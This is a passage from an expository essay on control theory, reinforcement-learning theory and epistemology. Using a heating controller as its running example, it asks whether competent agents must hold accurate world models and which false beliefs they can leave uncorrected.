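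Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. Harwood repeats an example in which a thermostat reliably brings a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, about 177 Celsius, and so scores very well. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clear it succeeds only some of the time, while one that does nothing gets the same result every day and so has lower entropy. Another reader replied that "good regulator" here means one that keeps the output regular, and that Conant and Ashby had been open about their choice of measure. The reply is fair to their mathematics, but it doesn't help anyone who cites the theorem to show that agents need models to achieve their goals.

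### Regulating by cause and by error

Richard Kennaway raised a different objection in the comments on Harwood's post. A room thermostat measures the outcome Z, the room temperature, which its own actions affect, rather than the system's state S, such as the weather. Kennaway concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats or any controller that senses the variable it controls. Others suggested dividing time into steps, so that each action depends on the previous temperature and affects the next one. Kennaway rejected this because a thermostat works in continuous time. He also pointed to a commercial precision temperature controller that senses only the temperature, and whose manual gives no sign of a model. One reader answered that the theorem is about optimal control, and that such devices are often good without being optimal.

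Conant and Ashby had considered regulation by error and thought it primitive. They gave the example of a cow, whose brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. This mechanism can't act until the blood has cooled. But when icy air passes over the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby argued that a regulator with information about the cause of a disturbance can in principle be perfect, while one that responds to errors can't.

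The integral controller has this limitation. If the outside temperature suddenly falls from 0 to minus 10, the boiler keeps supplying 4 kilowatts until the room begins to cool. It settles at the 6 kilowatts that minus 10 requires only after the room has recovered.

But regulation by cause is better only if the regulator has accurate and complete information about the causes. Another reader had proposed heating a house using outdoor measurements and a good model of heat flow, with no thermometer indoors. Kennaway listed what such a model would have to include: the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heat source, the people and pets in the room, the temperature of the rooms next door, and any other factors the designer had not thought of. An error about any of these would change the room temperature, and the controller could not detect the change. An ordinary thermostat needs none of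 this information. Kennaway remarked that it would work just as well if someone replaced the heater with one twice as powerful.

### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham's internal model principle, a 1976 result from control engineering, is more precise about what a regulator must contain. It applies to regulators that remove the error completely and keep doing so when properties of the system, such as k, change slightly. Such a regulator must use feedback from the variable it regulates and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. The forecast controller can also hold the room at exactly 20, but it fails as soon as someone opens a window and k changes.

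An integral controller counts as containing a model even though it has no description of the weather. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010), a mathematical study of how organisms adapt to changing signals, defines an internal model as a part of the system that the error drives and that, when the error is zero, can produce by itself every signal in the class to which the system must adapt. When the room is at 20 degrees, the integral controller's output stays at whatever value it has reached, so its rate of change is zero, like that of a constant outside temperature. The integrator therefore has the right pattern of change built in, and feedback from the thermometer supplies the particular value.

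Once the room has settled, an engineer who knows k can calculate the outside temperature from the boiler's output, since O = 20 − u/k. An output of 4 kilowatts means that it is 0 degrees outside. The controller could have a false outside temperature in its memory while its heating output, the part that affects the room, carried accurate information about the true one.

An integrator models only constant disturbances. Suppose the outside temperature falls steadily by 1 degree an hour. To keep up, the heat must rise by k, or 0.2 kilowatts, every hour, but the controller raises it only while there is an error. If c is 0.4 kilowatts per hour for each degree of error, the room stays half a degree too cold while the fall continues. A suitable controller with two integrators, one feeding the other, can remove this error. To cancel a regular cycle of warm days and cold nights, a controller needs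 a component that can oscillate with a period of 24 hours. If the component's period is 23 hours, some error will remain. A regulator therefore needs an accurate model of how temperatures change to avoid lasting errors, even though it can recover from a wrong value for today's temperature.

The general form of the principle relies on strong assumptions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, separate four of them:

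- The environment produces disturbances, and the controller and the system under its control cannot affect it.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller runs by itself, without responding to further input.
- In the long run, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Given the first three assumptions, the controller's behaviour is a simplified copy of the behaviour of the whole system, including the controller. The fourth is needed to make it a copy of the environment alone, but the researchers find this assumption hard to justify in practice. They also note that many controllers violate the third. For example, an on-off thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees violates it because the thermostat must keep responding to the thermometer while the room is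 within that range.

Even where the principle applies, it does not require a complete model of the surroundings. *The Internal Model Principle*, a non-technical account of Wonham's later, more abstract version, discusses a further condition called detectability. Two states of the world count as different only if they eventually lead the controller to behave differently. If a thermostat would behave identically in two towns for ever, the towns count as one state. Facts that never affect the controller's behaviour are therefore outside the model by definition, and the principle gives no reason to correct beliefs about them.

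### Interpreting a regulator as having beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace Conant and Ashby's mapping with something closer to belief. Their theorem covers agents that sense only part of their environment, including thermostats. It also requires an observer to decide what to treat as the agent and what as its goal.

The observer specifies a good set, which contains every combination of agent state and environment state that satisfies the goal. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a regulating set, meaning that if the agent and its environment start in the set, they never leave it. The observer can then say that an agent in a given state "believes" the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that agent state.

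For example, an on-off thermostat might control the boiler in a room that warms by 1 degree a minute when the boiler is on and cools by 1 degree a minute when it is off. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees. The thermostat switches the boiler on at 19, switches it off at 21, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Starting at 19 with the boiler on, the room warms to 20 and then 21, where the boiler switches off, then cools to 20 and then 19, where the boiler switches on again. These four combinations of temperature and boiler state form a regulating set. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the boiler is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off.

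The beliefs also have to change as a reasoner's would. Suppose the boiler is on and the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20, so a minute later the room must be at 20 or 21. If the thermometer then reads 21, the boiler switches off and the belief becomes "20 or 21", which includes the truth. If it reads 20, the boiler stays on and the belief remains "19 or 20", although a perfect reasoner would now be certain of 20. Virgo and colleagues permit this because an agent may forget details it doesn't need. An agent may add possibilities to those its evidence leaves open, but may not remove any.

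Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator of an environment exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment that update consistently and always imply that it is meeting its goal. The proof doesn't assume that the agent is simple or sees everything. But the resulting model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes. A detective, by contrast, eliminates suspects as clues come in, so the beliefs an observer attributes to the detective change with the investigation. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always begin by building a model.

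The theorem doesn't settle whether the thermostat believes it is in Lisbon. Suppose the thermostat would work identically in Helsinki and Lisbon, and the observer's description of the environment includes the city. If the regulating set contains both cities, the thermostat has no belief about which one it is in. A set that contains only Lisbon is equally valid, because a house doesn't change cities, but with that set the thermostat is certain that it is in Lisbon. Virgo and colleagues accept that different regulating sets lead to different beliefs, and that an agent may be in an environment other than the one its beliefs are about. McCarthy's preference for ascribing as few beliefs as possible would favour the set with both cities.

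### Which distinctions an agent can drop

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, ask how much detail a description of the world needs. They often represent a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. State abstraction treats several states as one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) combines earlier rules for doing this in a single framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types of state abstraction.

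Under the strictest rule, two states can be merged only if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. A controller following this rule could ignore the colour of the living-room walls, but it could not treat a 19-degree room in Helsinki and one in Lisbon as the same state, because the Helsinki room cools faster when the boiler is off.

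A looser rule merges two states if the same action is best in both and the best achievable result is equally good. In both cities, the controller should switch the boiler on at 19 degrees, and doing so keeps the room comfortable. If comfort is all that matters, the controller can ignore which city it is in and still find the best plan. But if the owner also cares about the heating bill, the results are no longer equally good, so the states can't be merged under this rule.

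The most permissive rule merges two states whenever the same action is best in both, however much the results differ. This can go wrong when the agent plans ahead. At three in the morning, a controller can preheat a room to 19 degrees by seven, with a penalty of 2. If it waits, the room will be at 15 degrees by seven, and the family's discomfort will carry a penalty of 10. Turning on the heating is the best action at seven in either case, so the rule merges the two states. The controller then sees no benefit in preheating, so it waits and incurs the penalty of 10. The rule discarded the temperature difference because it didn't affect the best action at seven, but the controller needed it at three to decide whether to preheat.

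Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that rules for merging only exactly equivalent states are of little use where no two situations are quite alike. They study agents that merge nearly equivalent states, and derive limits on how much performance the agents can lose. For example, if the forecast controller stores the outside temperature to the nearest 5 degrees, its belief is wrong by at most 2.5 degrees, and the room stays within 2.5 degrees of its target. Later work on value equivalence similarly judges learned world models by whether they give the right values for plans.

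### Leaving a fact out and getting it wrong

Abstraction shows which facts an agent can do without, but not that the agent can safely be wrong about them. A controller for a house in Helsinki that stores no city doesn't distinguish Helsinki from Lisbon, whereas one that stores Lisbon does distinguish them and has the wrong location for the house.

The updating rule in Virgo and colleagues' theorem precisely distinguishes forgetting from false belief. Forgetting enlarges the set of states the agent considers possible, so the true state stays in it, and a regulator whose actions work for every state in the set will still succeed. A false belief excludes the true state, so the guarantee of success no longer covers the agent's actual situation. The agent may still succeed, as the integral controller does with a false outside temperature, but only because its actions don't depend on the belief.

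A false belief can do less harm than no belief. The forecast controller must supply 1.8 kilowatts when it is 11 degrees outside and 6.4 when it is minus 12, so no single setting suits both. If someone deletes its entry for the outside temperature, it needs a default setting. Suppose the default is 6.4 kilowatts, to keep the pipes from freezing on the coldest nights. At 0 degrees outside, the room then settles at 32 degrees, 12 above the target, whereas the false belief that it was 5 degrees outside left the room at 15, 5 below the target. The integral controller would still bring the room to 20 without the entry, so its owner can delete a false one without finding out the true temperature.

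## How does the need for an accurate model grow as goals multiply?

An integral controller needs only an accurate thermometer to keep a room at 20 degrees. Suppose the controller in the Helsinki house has five false entries in its memory. They list the outside temperature as 5 degrees instead of 0, the heat loss k as 0.16 kilowatts per degree instead of 0.2, the city as Lisbon, the boiler's age as 5 years instead of 20, and the front door as red instead of green. As long as the only goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, the controller reads none of these entries, so the errors do no harm.

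The owner then asks the controller to keep the air as moist as possible without water condensing on the windows. The controller can measure humidity but has to work out the temperature of the glass from the outside temperature, which it believes is 5 degrees. If that were true, the inner side of the glass would be at 14 degrees and water would condense on it at a relative humidity of 68 per cent, so the controller lets the humidity rise to 67. It is really 0 degrees outside, so the glass is at 12 degrees, condensation starts at 60 per cent, and the windows get wet.

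The owner next asks for a lower electricity bill. When the family is out for ten hours, keeping the room at 15 degrees instead of 20 saves k × 5 × 10 kilowatt-hours, if we ignore the time the room takes to cool and warm up. The true saving is 10 kilowatt-hours, but the controller calculates 8. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it expects to save 80 cents when it would save a euro. Reheating the room in the evening, when electricity is more expensive, adds 90 cents, so the controller wrongly decides to leave the heating on. It also looks up the electricity tariff for Lisbon and heats the water tank at the wrong hours. When the boiler finally breaks down and the owner asks whether to repair or replace it, the controller recommends an expensive repair because it believes the boiler is nearly new.

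| False entry | Temperature only | Humidity added | Bill added | Repair advice added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside temperature | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Heat loss k | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| City | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| Boiler's age | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| Colour of front door | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

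An added goal can also make an error harmless again. If the owner starts drying laundry in the living room and wants the fan at full speed all day, the best fan setting no longer depends on the outside temperature. When several goals affect one choice, a strong one may determine it regardless of the facts. Harm grows steadily in the table only because the controller has to do well at each goal separately.

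### Models that serve the same purposes

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of which errors a set of purposes allows. In their work, a model consists of the reward an agent expects from each action and the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function assigns each state a number for how good it is to be there. To evaluate a policy, an agent repeatedly updates its values:

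new value of a state = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

The discount γ is less than 1, so later rewards get less weight. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in the set. An agent that uses only those policies and functions can swap one model for the other without affecting its planning.

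For example, suppose that after the boiler has run for five minutes, the room will be at 19, 20 or 21 degrees with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A value function for comfort assigns 1 to 20 degrees and 0 to the other temperatures, so its expected value is 0.6. A false model with probabilities 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05 gives the same expected value, as does any other model in which 20 degrees has a probability of 0.6.

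A second value function, for the heat stored in the room, assigns 0, 1 and 2 to the three temperatures. Its true expected value is 1, but the false model gives 0.7. Any acceptable model must now give 20 degrees a probability of 0.6 and have an expected value of 1 for stored heat, so it must give 21 degrees a probability of 0.2. The two value functions therefore rule out every false model of this action. A third value function that was the sum of comfort and stored heat would rule out nothing more.

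Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models can only shrink or stay the same as policies and functions are added, and calculate how fast it shrinks. With S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions, the number of quantities in the model that can still vary freely is at most:

S × (S × A − m × k)

Value functions are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others, and a similar condition applies to policies. A model with 10 states and 3 actions starts with 270 free probabilities. Three independent policies and five independent value functions reduce this to at most 150, and three policies with ten functions leave only the true model. With one policy and ten functions, up to 200 can remain free, because values under a single policy can't determine what every action does. The number of goals is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model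 must be, since a hundred goals that all depend on comfort allow the same errors as one.

Trying to be accurate about everything can make a limited agent worse at its task. The usual way to fit a model is to choose the one that makes the observed events most probable. Suppose the controller has room for only one of two rough models of the boiler, the false one above or another with probabilities 0.2, 0.55 and 0.25. After a long record of observations, the usual method selects the second, which is closer to the truth overall. But the second is wrong about comfort and the first is exactly right, so a designer who knows that comfort is the only goal should prefer the first. Grimm and colleagues prove that the usual method can select the worse model for the task whenever an agent can't represent the true model.

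### Remembering before the goal is known

Agents often have to decide what to remember before they know what they will need it for. Suppose the controller receives weather data during the day and a request from the owner in the evening, and can keep only a short note in between. The data put the chance of a cold night at 10, 30, 60 or 90 per cent. If the owner only ever asks about preheating, which costs 2 and avoids a loss of 10 on a cold night, the controller needs to know only whether the chance is above 20 per cent, so the note can be a yes or a no.

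The owner might instead ask whether to drain the garden tap, which is worthwhile if the chance is above 50 per cent. The note then has to show whether the chance is 10 per cent, 30 per cent or one of the two higher figures. If the owner might also ask whether to bring in firewood, which is worthwhile above 80 per cent, the note has to distinguish all four figures. Each request needs only a yes or a no, but the controller has to write the note before it knows which request is coming.

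Wentworth uses this idea in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* to repair Conant and Ashby's theorem, in which a "model" was only a mapping from states to actions. In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary, then receives more data that determine which of many decision problems it faces. If the problems are varied enough, the shortest summary that allows the best decision in all of them is equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the earlier data.

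The proof has two cases. If two datasets lead to the same probabilities, they call for the same decision in every problem, so the shortest summary doesn't distinguish between them. If they lead to different probabilities, they call for different decisions in at least one problem, by the definition of "varied enough", so the summary has to distinguish between them.

Storage must also be limited, because otherwise the controller could keep all its raw readings and work out a probability only when the owner asked. And if nobody will ever ask about firewood, the controller can record 90 per cent when the data support 60 without making a worse decision.

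Wentworth's result requires the summary to match the evidence, which may be misleading. If the weather data come from Lisbon and the controller has no reason to doubt them, even the best possible summary will contain a false belief about Helsinki. The result also allows any code that distinguishes different probabilities, so a note reading "Lisbon" could stand for a 90 per cent chance of cold.

### Coping with changed conditions

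A false belief that is harmless in normal conditions can become harmful when the environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether an agent that copes with many such changes must have a causal model, meaning one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. The changes they consider are interventions on single variables, such as fixing or shifting a variable's value, and random mixtures of these. They measure performance by regret, the expected utility an agent loses by not following the best policy.

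In almost every problem that meets Richens and Everitt's assumptions, an observer who knows the agent's utilities and its best decisions under all these changes can reconstruct the causal network and its probabilities. The reconstruction covers every variable that affects the agent's utility, directly or through others. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. While the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for an agent to keep its regret low.

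The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Take the controller in the milder town, where one October night in ten is cold. As before, preheating is better when the chance of cold is above 0.2. Imagine an experimenter who makes the night cold with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of cold is then:

q + (1 − q) × 0.1

This reaches 0.2 when q is about 0.11, so a controller that knows q and is right about the weather starts preheating at that value. An observer who sees the switch can infer the figure of 0.1.

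Now suppose the controller falsely believes that only one night in a hundred is cold. It correctly waits in normal conditions. But as the experimenter raises q, it keeps waiting until q reaches about 0.19. Just before that point, waiting has a true expected cost of about 2.7, compared with 2 for preheating. A controller that must keep its regret below 0.5 under every change can't hold this belief, but one allowed a regret of up to 0.8 can.

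The observer couldn't draw this conclusion without knowing the utilities. A controller that put the chance of cold at 0.2 would switch at the same value of q if preheating lowered its utility by about 2.9. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that the same behaviour is generally consistent with many combinations of model and goal.

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that affect the utility. In the preheating problem, these are the city and the weather. The telephone dialling code depends on the city but doesn't affect the cost, so the controller can be wrong about it and still cope with every change. The theorem also doesn't apply when an agent's decisions affect its utility by altering the environment. This excludes an ordinary thermostat, whose decisions warm the room. Finally, the theorem holds for "almost every problem" rather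 than all of them. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the cost varies from night to night but not its average.

### Goals with many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent that acts repeatedly and changes its surroundings can become good at achieving many goals without learning how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that this was possible, arguing that the world is its own best model.

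The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. Every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state and never chooses at random. Its goal can be any sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in any of its sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance.

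Suppose the house has a sticky valve that opens 3 times in 10 when the controller sends the command, and that the controller can close the valve and try again. An experimenter gives the controller a goal with two alternatives, which are that the valve opens at most r times in ten attempts or that it opens more than r times. The controller's first action commits it to one of these. When r is 2, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a 62 per cent chance. When r is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65 per cent chance. From the controller's switch between these two values, the experimenter can tell that the valve opens about 3 times in 10.

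A controller that believed the valve opened half the time would not switch until r was 5. With r at 4, it would choose "more than 4", which has a 15 per cent chance of success, when the alternative has an 85 per cent chance. A controller that put the chance of opening at 0.33 would make the same choices here as an accurate one, so its smaller error does no harm. But smaller errors matter when goals are longer. If the experimenter asks about 1,000 attempts and sets r at 315, this controller chooses "more than 315", which has a 14 per cent chance of success.

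Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a competent agent determines an estimate of every transition probability p, with an error of at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a true probability of 0.3, this gives the following limits:

| Depth of goals, n | Success at least 90 per cent of the best possible | Success at least 10 per cent of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
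| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that usually fails needs an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Over 10,000 attempts, with r at 3,150, the controller that estimates the chance at 0.33 chooses an alternative with about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. That is far too low even if the standard is only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

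For each transition, the proof requires competence at only about n either-or goals, not at every possible goal. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

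Short-sighted agents are different. Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if its goals concern only the state immediately after its next action. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. Suppose a gentle push opens the valve 30 per cent of the time and a hard one 20 per cent. A controller that only wants the valve open at the next moment only has to know that the gentle push is more likely to work. It would make the same choice if it believed the chances were 90 and 10 per cent. Such an agent could have as many goals as there are states and still be badly wrong about every probability, provided it ranked its actions correctly.

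An agent also needs less causal knowledge to do well at new goals than to cope with changed conditions. Misted windows and moist air usually occur together, so a controller could predict both well, and do well at any new goal concerning them, while falsely believing that the mist makes the air moist. But if the owner fits warmer glass that never mists over, the controller will conclude that the air is dry and turn off the fan. Richens and colleagues show that the probabilities of moving from one state to the next generally don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) finds the same limit for agents that may choose at random and need only do well on average.

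### Random choices and hidden states

An agent might avoid learning about the valve by tossing a coin to choose between the two alternatives. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that this works only if the standard of success is low. One of the alternatives must occur, so a coin toss succeeds half the time whatever the facts, which is always at least half as good as the best choice. An agent that must do better than half as well as the best choice can't ignore the probabilities of the alternatives. Its policy then determines those probabilities to within an error that still shrinks as goals get longer, though more slowly when the agent is only slightly better than the coin.

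Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The goal that the valve open exactly 3 times in 10 attempts already combines 120 sequences of successes and failures. Each of his new goals offers a choice between only two sequences. If a valve opens 30 per cent of the time, one opening is more likely than four failures in a row (24 per cent) but less likely than three in a row (34 per cent). If a perfect agent chooses the likelier sequence both times, we can infer that the probability of opening is between 0.28 and 0.32.

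Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see the state of its environment, even if every state looks the same. This is because the goals have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random, since it will eventually reach the valve and try it the required number of times. It only has to know which alternative to commit to at the start. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if delay were penalized.

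The result also depends on the goals being about the true state. An agent whose goals concern only its own observations may not need to know how the world works, and if everything looks the same to it, it doesn't need to know anything. If the heating controller falsely believes its thermometer is accurate when it reads 2 degrees too high, the room stays at 18 degrees. That is a failure if the goal is a room at 20 degrees, but not if the goal is a reading of 20. Only the first goal gives the controller a reason to check the thermometer, even though the two goals could be written in nearly the same words.

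### What a competent agent can still get wrong

Real agents are usually better at some things than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that chooses actions based only on the current state and goal will fall short of any fixed standard of success, however low, on some sufficiently deep goal. The theorem of Richens and colleagues can still apply to such an agent up to a limited depth, but we shouldn't expect the agent's model to be accurate everywhere.

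Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They test the agent on goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition, and prove that if the agent does well on these goals, its policy determines an accurate estimate of the transition's probability. In one comparison at a depth of 100, their worst-case error was 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent for the earlier theorem. They also show that a policy may be consistent with a model that differs from the real environment on transitions that were not tested.

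One experiment used a maze with 625 cells and an agent whose model was accurate only in places. The agent found a key and opened a door by a nearly perfect route when these were at transitions that had passed the test, but it often went in circles when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed. It didn't need to know the second set of places to succeed in the first. This is good evidence that a capable agent can leave much of its model uncorrected. However, the test uses the true probabilities to decide which transitions pass, so the low errors among those transitions partly reflect selection.

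An agent can also be wrong about rare events. Suppose a boiler has a one in a thousand chance of leaking when it starts. For an agent that achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 101, Richens and colleagues' theorem allows an error of almost 0.005 in that probability. The agent's policy might suit a boiler that never leaks, or one that leaks more than five times as often. A leak could ruin the house, but competence in the theorem depends only on how often the agent reaches its goals, however bad its failures are.

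The theorems concern how states follow one another, so they hardly apply to facts that never change. Richens and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other, but a house in Helsinki can't move to Lisbon, so the city can't be part of the state. The city matters only through its effects, such as how quickly the room cools, and a controller can have these right while its memory wrongly lists the city as Lisbon. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's policy contains the information needed to recover the model, just as the settled output of an integral controller carries information about the weather. They make no claim about what the agent knows, or even that it uses the recovered model to plan.

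The argument requires the agent to be competent in the real environment. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is competent only by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. A controller that plans skilfully for Lisbon would reveal accurate beliefs about Lisbon.

None of this requires even a very general agent to be right about everything. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says that such an agent's world model needs to capture only what is useful for prediction and decisions. An agent with many independent goals has many more useful facts to know than a thermostat does, and long goals require it to know them more precisely. But if the colour of the front door affects nothing in the states and goals that a designer has specified, the agent can reach all of those goals, at any depth, while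 wrongly believing that the door is red.

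## If the goal is an accurate model of the world, must every error be corrected?

A heating controller that wrongly believes the front door is red can still keep the house warm. But if its goal is an accurate model of the world, that belief is a failure in itself, even if the controller never acts on it. No false belief is strictly irrelevant to such an agent. It is less obvious whether the agent should correct every one, because checking takes resources and "accurate" has more than one meaning.

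### Believing truths and avoiding errors

William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1897) that knowing the truth and avoiding error are separate aims. Someone who stops falsely believing that a door is red may start believing, also falsely, that it is blue, or may end up with no opinion. An agent with no beliefs would make no errors but know nothing, while an agent that believed everything it heard would learn many truths and make many errors.

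A simple scoring rule shows how the aims can conflict. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each true belief, loses c points for each false one and gets nothing where it has no belief. If it thinks the door is green with probability p, believing so earns it p − c(1 − p) points on average. That is better than having no belief only if:

p > c/(1 + c)

If an agent considers a false belief as bad as a true belief is good (c = 1), it should believe anything it thinks more likely than not. If it considers a false belief nine times as bad as a true one is good (c = 9), it should believe only what it is more than 90 per cent sure of.

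James thought that how much people fear error, compared with missing a truth, depends on their temperament, though he didn't use numbers. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had urged people never to believe anything on insufficient evidence, which amounts to a very high c. James compared this to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

Even so, James defended believing ahead of the evidence only where the choice is important and can't wait, so he would not have encouraged anyone to guess the colour of a door. On a question like the nature of X-rays, then newly discovered, he thought most people should suspend judgment because the answer made no difference to them. He added that someone with no interest in the result makes a hopeless investigator. If he was right, an agent may need to care a little about a question to notice evidence that its belief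 is wrong.

An agent that discovers a false belief can avoid the error by deleting it, but if it also aims to believe truths, it needs a true belief to replace it. If only the overall balance of truths and errors matters, it may do best to keep the false belief. For example, if changing the city in the controller's memory would erase 500 accurate weather readings that it can't recover, keeping Lisbon would leave it with one error and 500 truths.

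*Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, which discusses the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's work, objects to theories that derive reasons for belief from such totals. Such theories imply that a person can have reason to believe something against decisive evidence if doing so would lead to more true beliefs later. *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker 2013) compares this to the implausible trade-offs that arise in ethics when only the total good counts. The controller's owner may still be right to keep the weather log, but the 500 readings are a reason to leave an entry in memory, not evidence that the house is in Lisbon.

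### Measuring accuracy

The Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities, gives a more precise measure of accuracy. When an agent assigns probability p to a claim, its error is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. A designer can weight each error by how much the claim matters, then add up the weighted errors. A lower total means the agent is more accurate.

Suppose the controller is 90 per cent confident in each of three false claims, so each has an error of 0.81. Checking a claim would lower that confidence to 10 per cent and reduce the error by 0.8, to 0.01. Each check carries a penalty of 0.1, in the same units as the score.

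| False belief | Weight | Gain from correcting it | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house is in Lisbon | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The boiler is five years old | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| The front door is red | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Only the first belief is worth correcting. Given the resources a check takes here, a belief needs a weight above 0.125 to justify one. If a check took fewer resources, the boiler's age would be worth correcting too, but the door's colour would not be, however few it took. The goal of an accurate model was supposed to make every error matter, but with these weights, whether to correct an error depends on its relevance again.

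The designer could give every belief the same weight. If that weight is 1, all three checks are worthwhile. But the score then depends on which beliefs the designer counts. A controller with 97 true beliefs and 3 false ones is wrong about 3 per cent of what it believes. If it memorises 900 entries from a multiplication table, the figure drops to 0.3 per cent, even though the controller has corrected none of its false beliefs, including the belief that it is in Lisbon.

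The Brier score also assigns a value to each of James's two aims. If the controller gives up its belief about the city, moving from 0.9 to 0.5, its error falls from 0.81 to 0.25. Moving from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the error by only another 0.24. Giving up a confident false belief therefore brings 70 per cent of the benefit of correcting it.

The figures in the table are those of an observer who knows that the beliefs are false. The controller itself is 90 per cent sure that it is in Lisbon, so it expects an error of only:

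0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

The agent would expect to save at most 0.09 even from a check that was certain to reveal the truth. That is less than the cost of 0.1, so it wouldn't check even the belief with a weight of 1. If it were only 80 per cent sure, it would expect to save 0.16 and would make the check. The controller was likewise too sure of mild weather to buy a forecast, and an agent whose goal is accuracy can fail to check for the same reason.

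### Grimm's dilemma

Philosophers face a similar problem with weights when they try to explain what makes a belief justified. The philosopher Stephen Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Normativity*, who is not the Grimm of the value equivalence research, criticises what he calls the teleological account. On this account, a belief is good or bad, as a belief, according to how well it promotes whatever has intrinsic epistemic value, meaning whatever is worth having for its own sake from the standpoint of knowledge. Grimm attributes versions of this account to Alvin Goldman, William Alston and Michael Lynch, all of whom think that true belief has this value. His argument runs as follows:

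1. A belief earns praise or criticism only for how well it promotes things with intrinsic epistemic value.
2. True beliefs have this value either only on topics that interest us or on every topic.
3. If they have it only on topics that interest us, a belief about something trivial has nothing of value to promote, so criticism of it is out of place.
4. But criticism of careless beliefs about trivia is not out of place.
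5. If true beliefs have the value on every topic, it is worth finding out even the most trivial fact for its own sake.
6. That is deeply implausible.

Grimm concludes that the account fails on either view of which truths have value. Goldman and Alston count only truths about topics of interest. Goldman, for example, sees no value in learning who is 323rd in the telephone directory of Wichita, Kansas, or who came sixth in the women's breaststroke at the 1976 Olympics. Lynch counts truths about every topic, though he accepts that people usually have better things to do than collect such facts.

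Grimm supports the fourth step by imagining someone who idly scans a desk for specks of dust and, after some distracted counting, decides that there are 18. This belief is hardly better than a guess, so it is unjustified even if there are 18 specks. A score that gave dust zero weight would rate it the same as a belief based on a careful count.

A defender of Goldman might reply that anyone who counts the dust must have some interest in it. Grimm answers that this interest is practical, such as a wish to put off work, whereas Goldman's account was supposed to rest on curiosity. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, recommends avoiding the problem by choosing a belief that someone forms automatically, without having wondered about it. It also notes that a trivial belief can be valuable if it helps someone reach a true belief about something important,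 so the example has to be a belief with no such connection.

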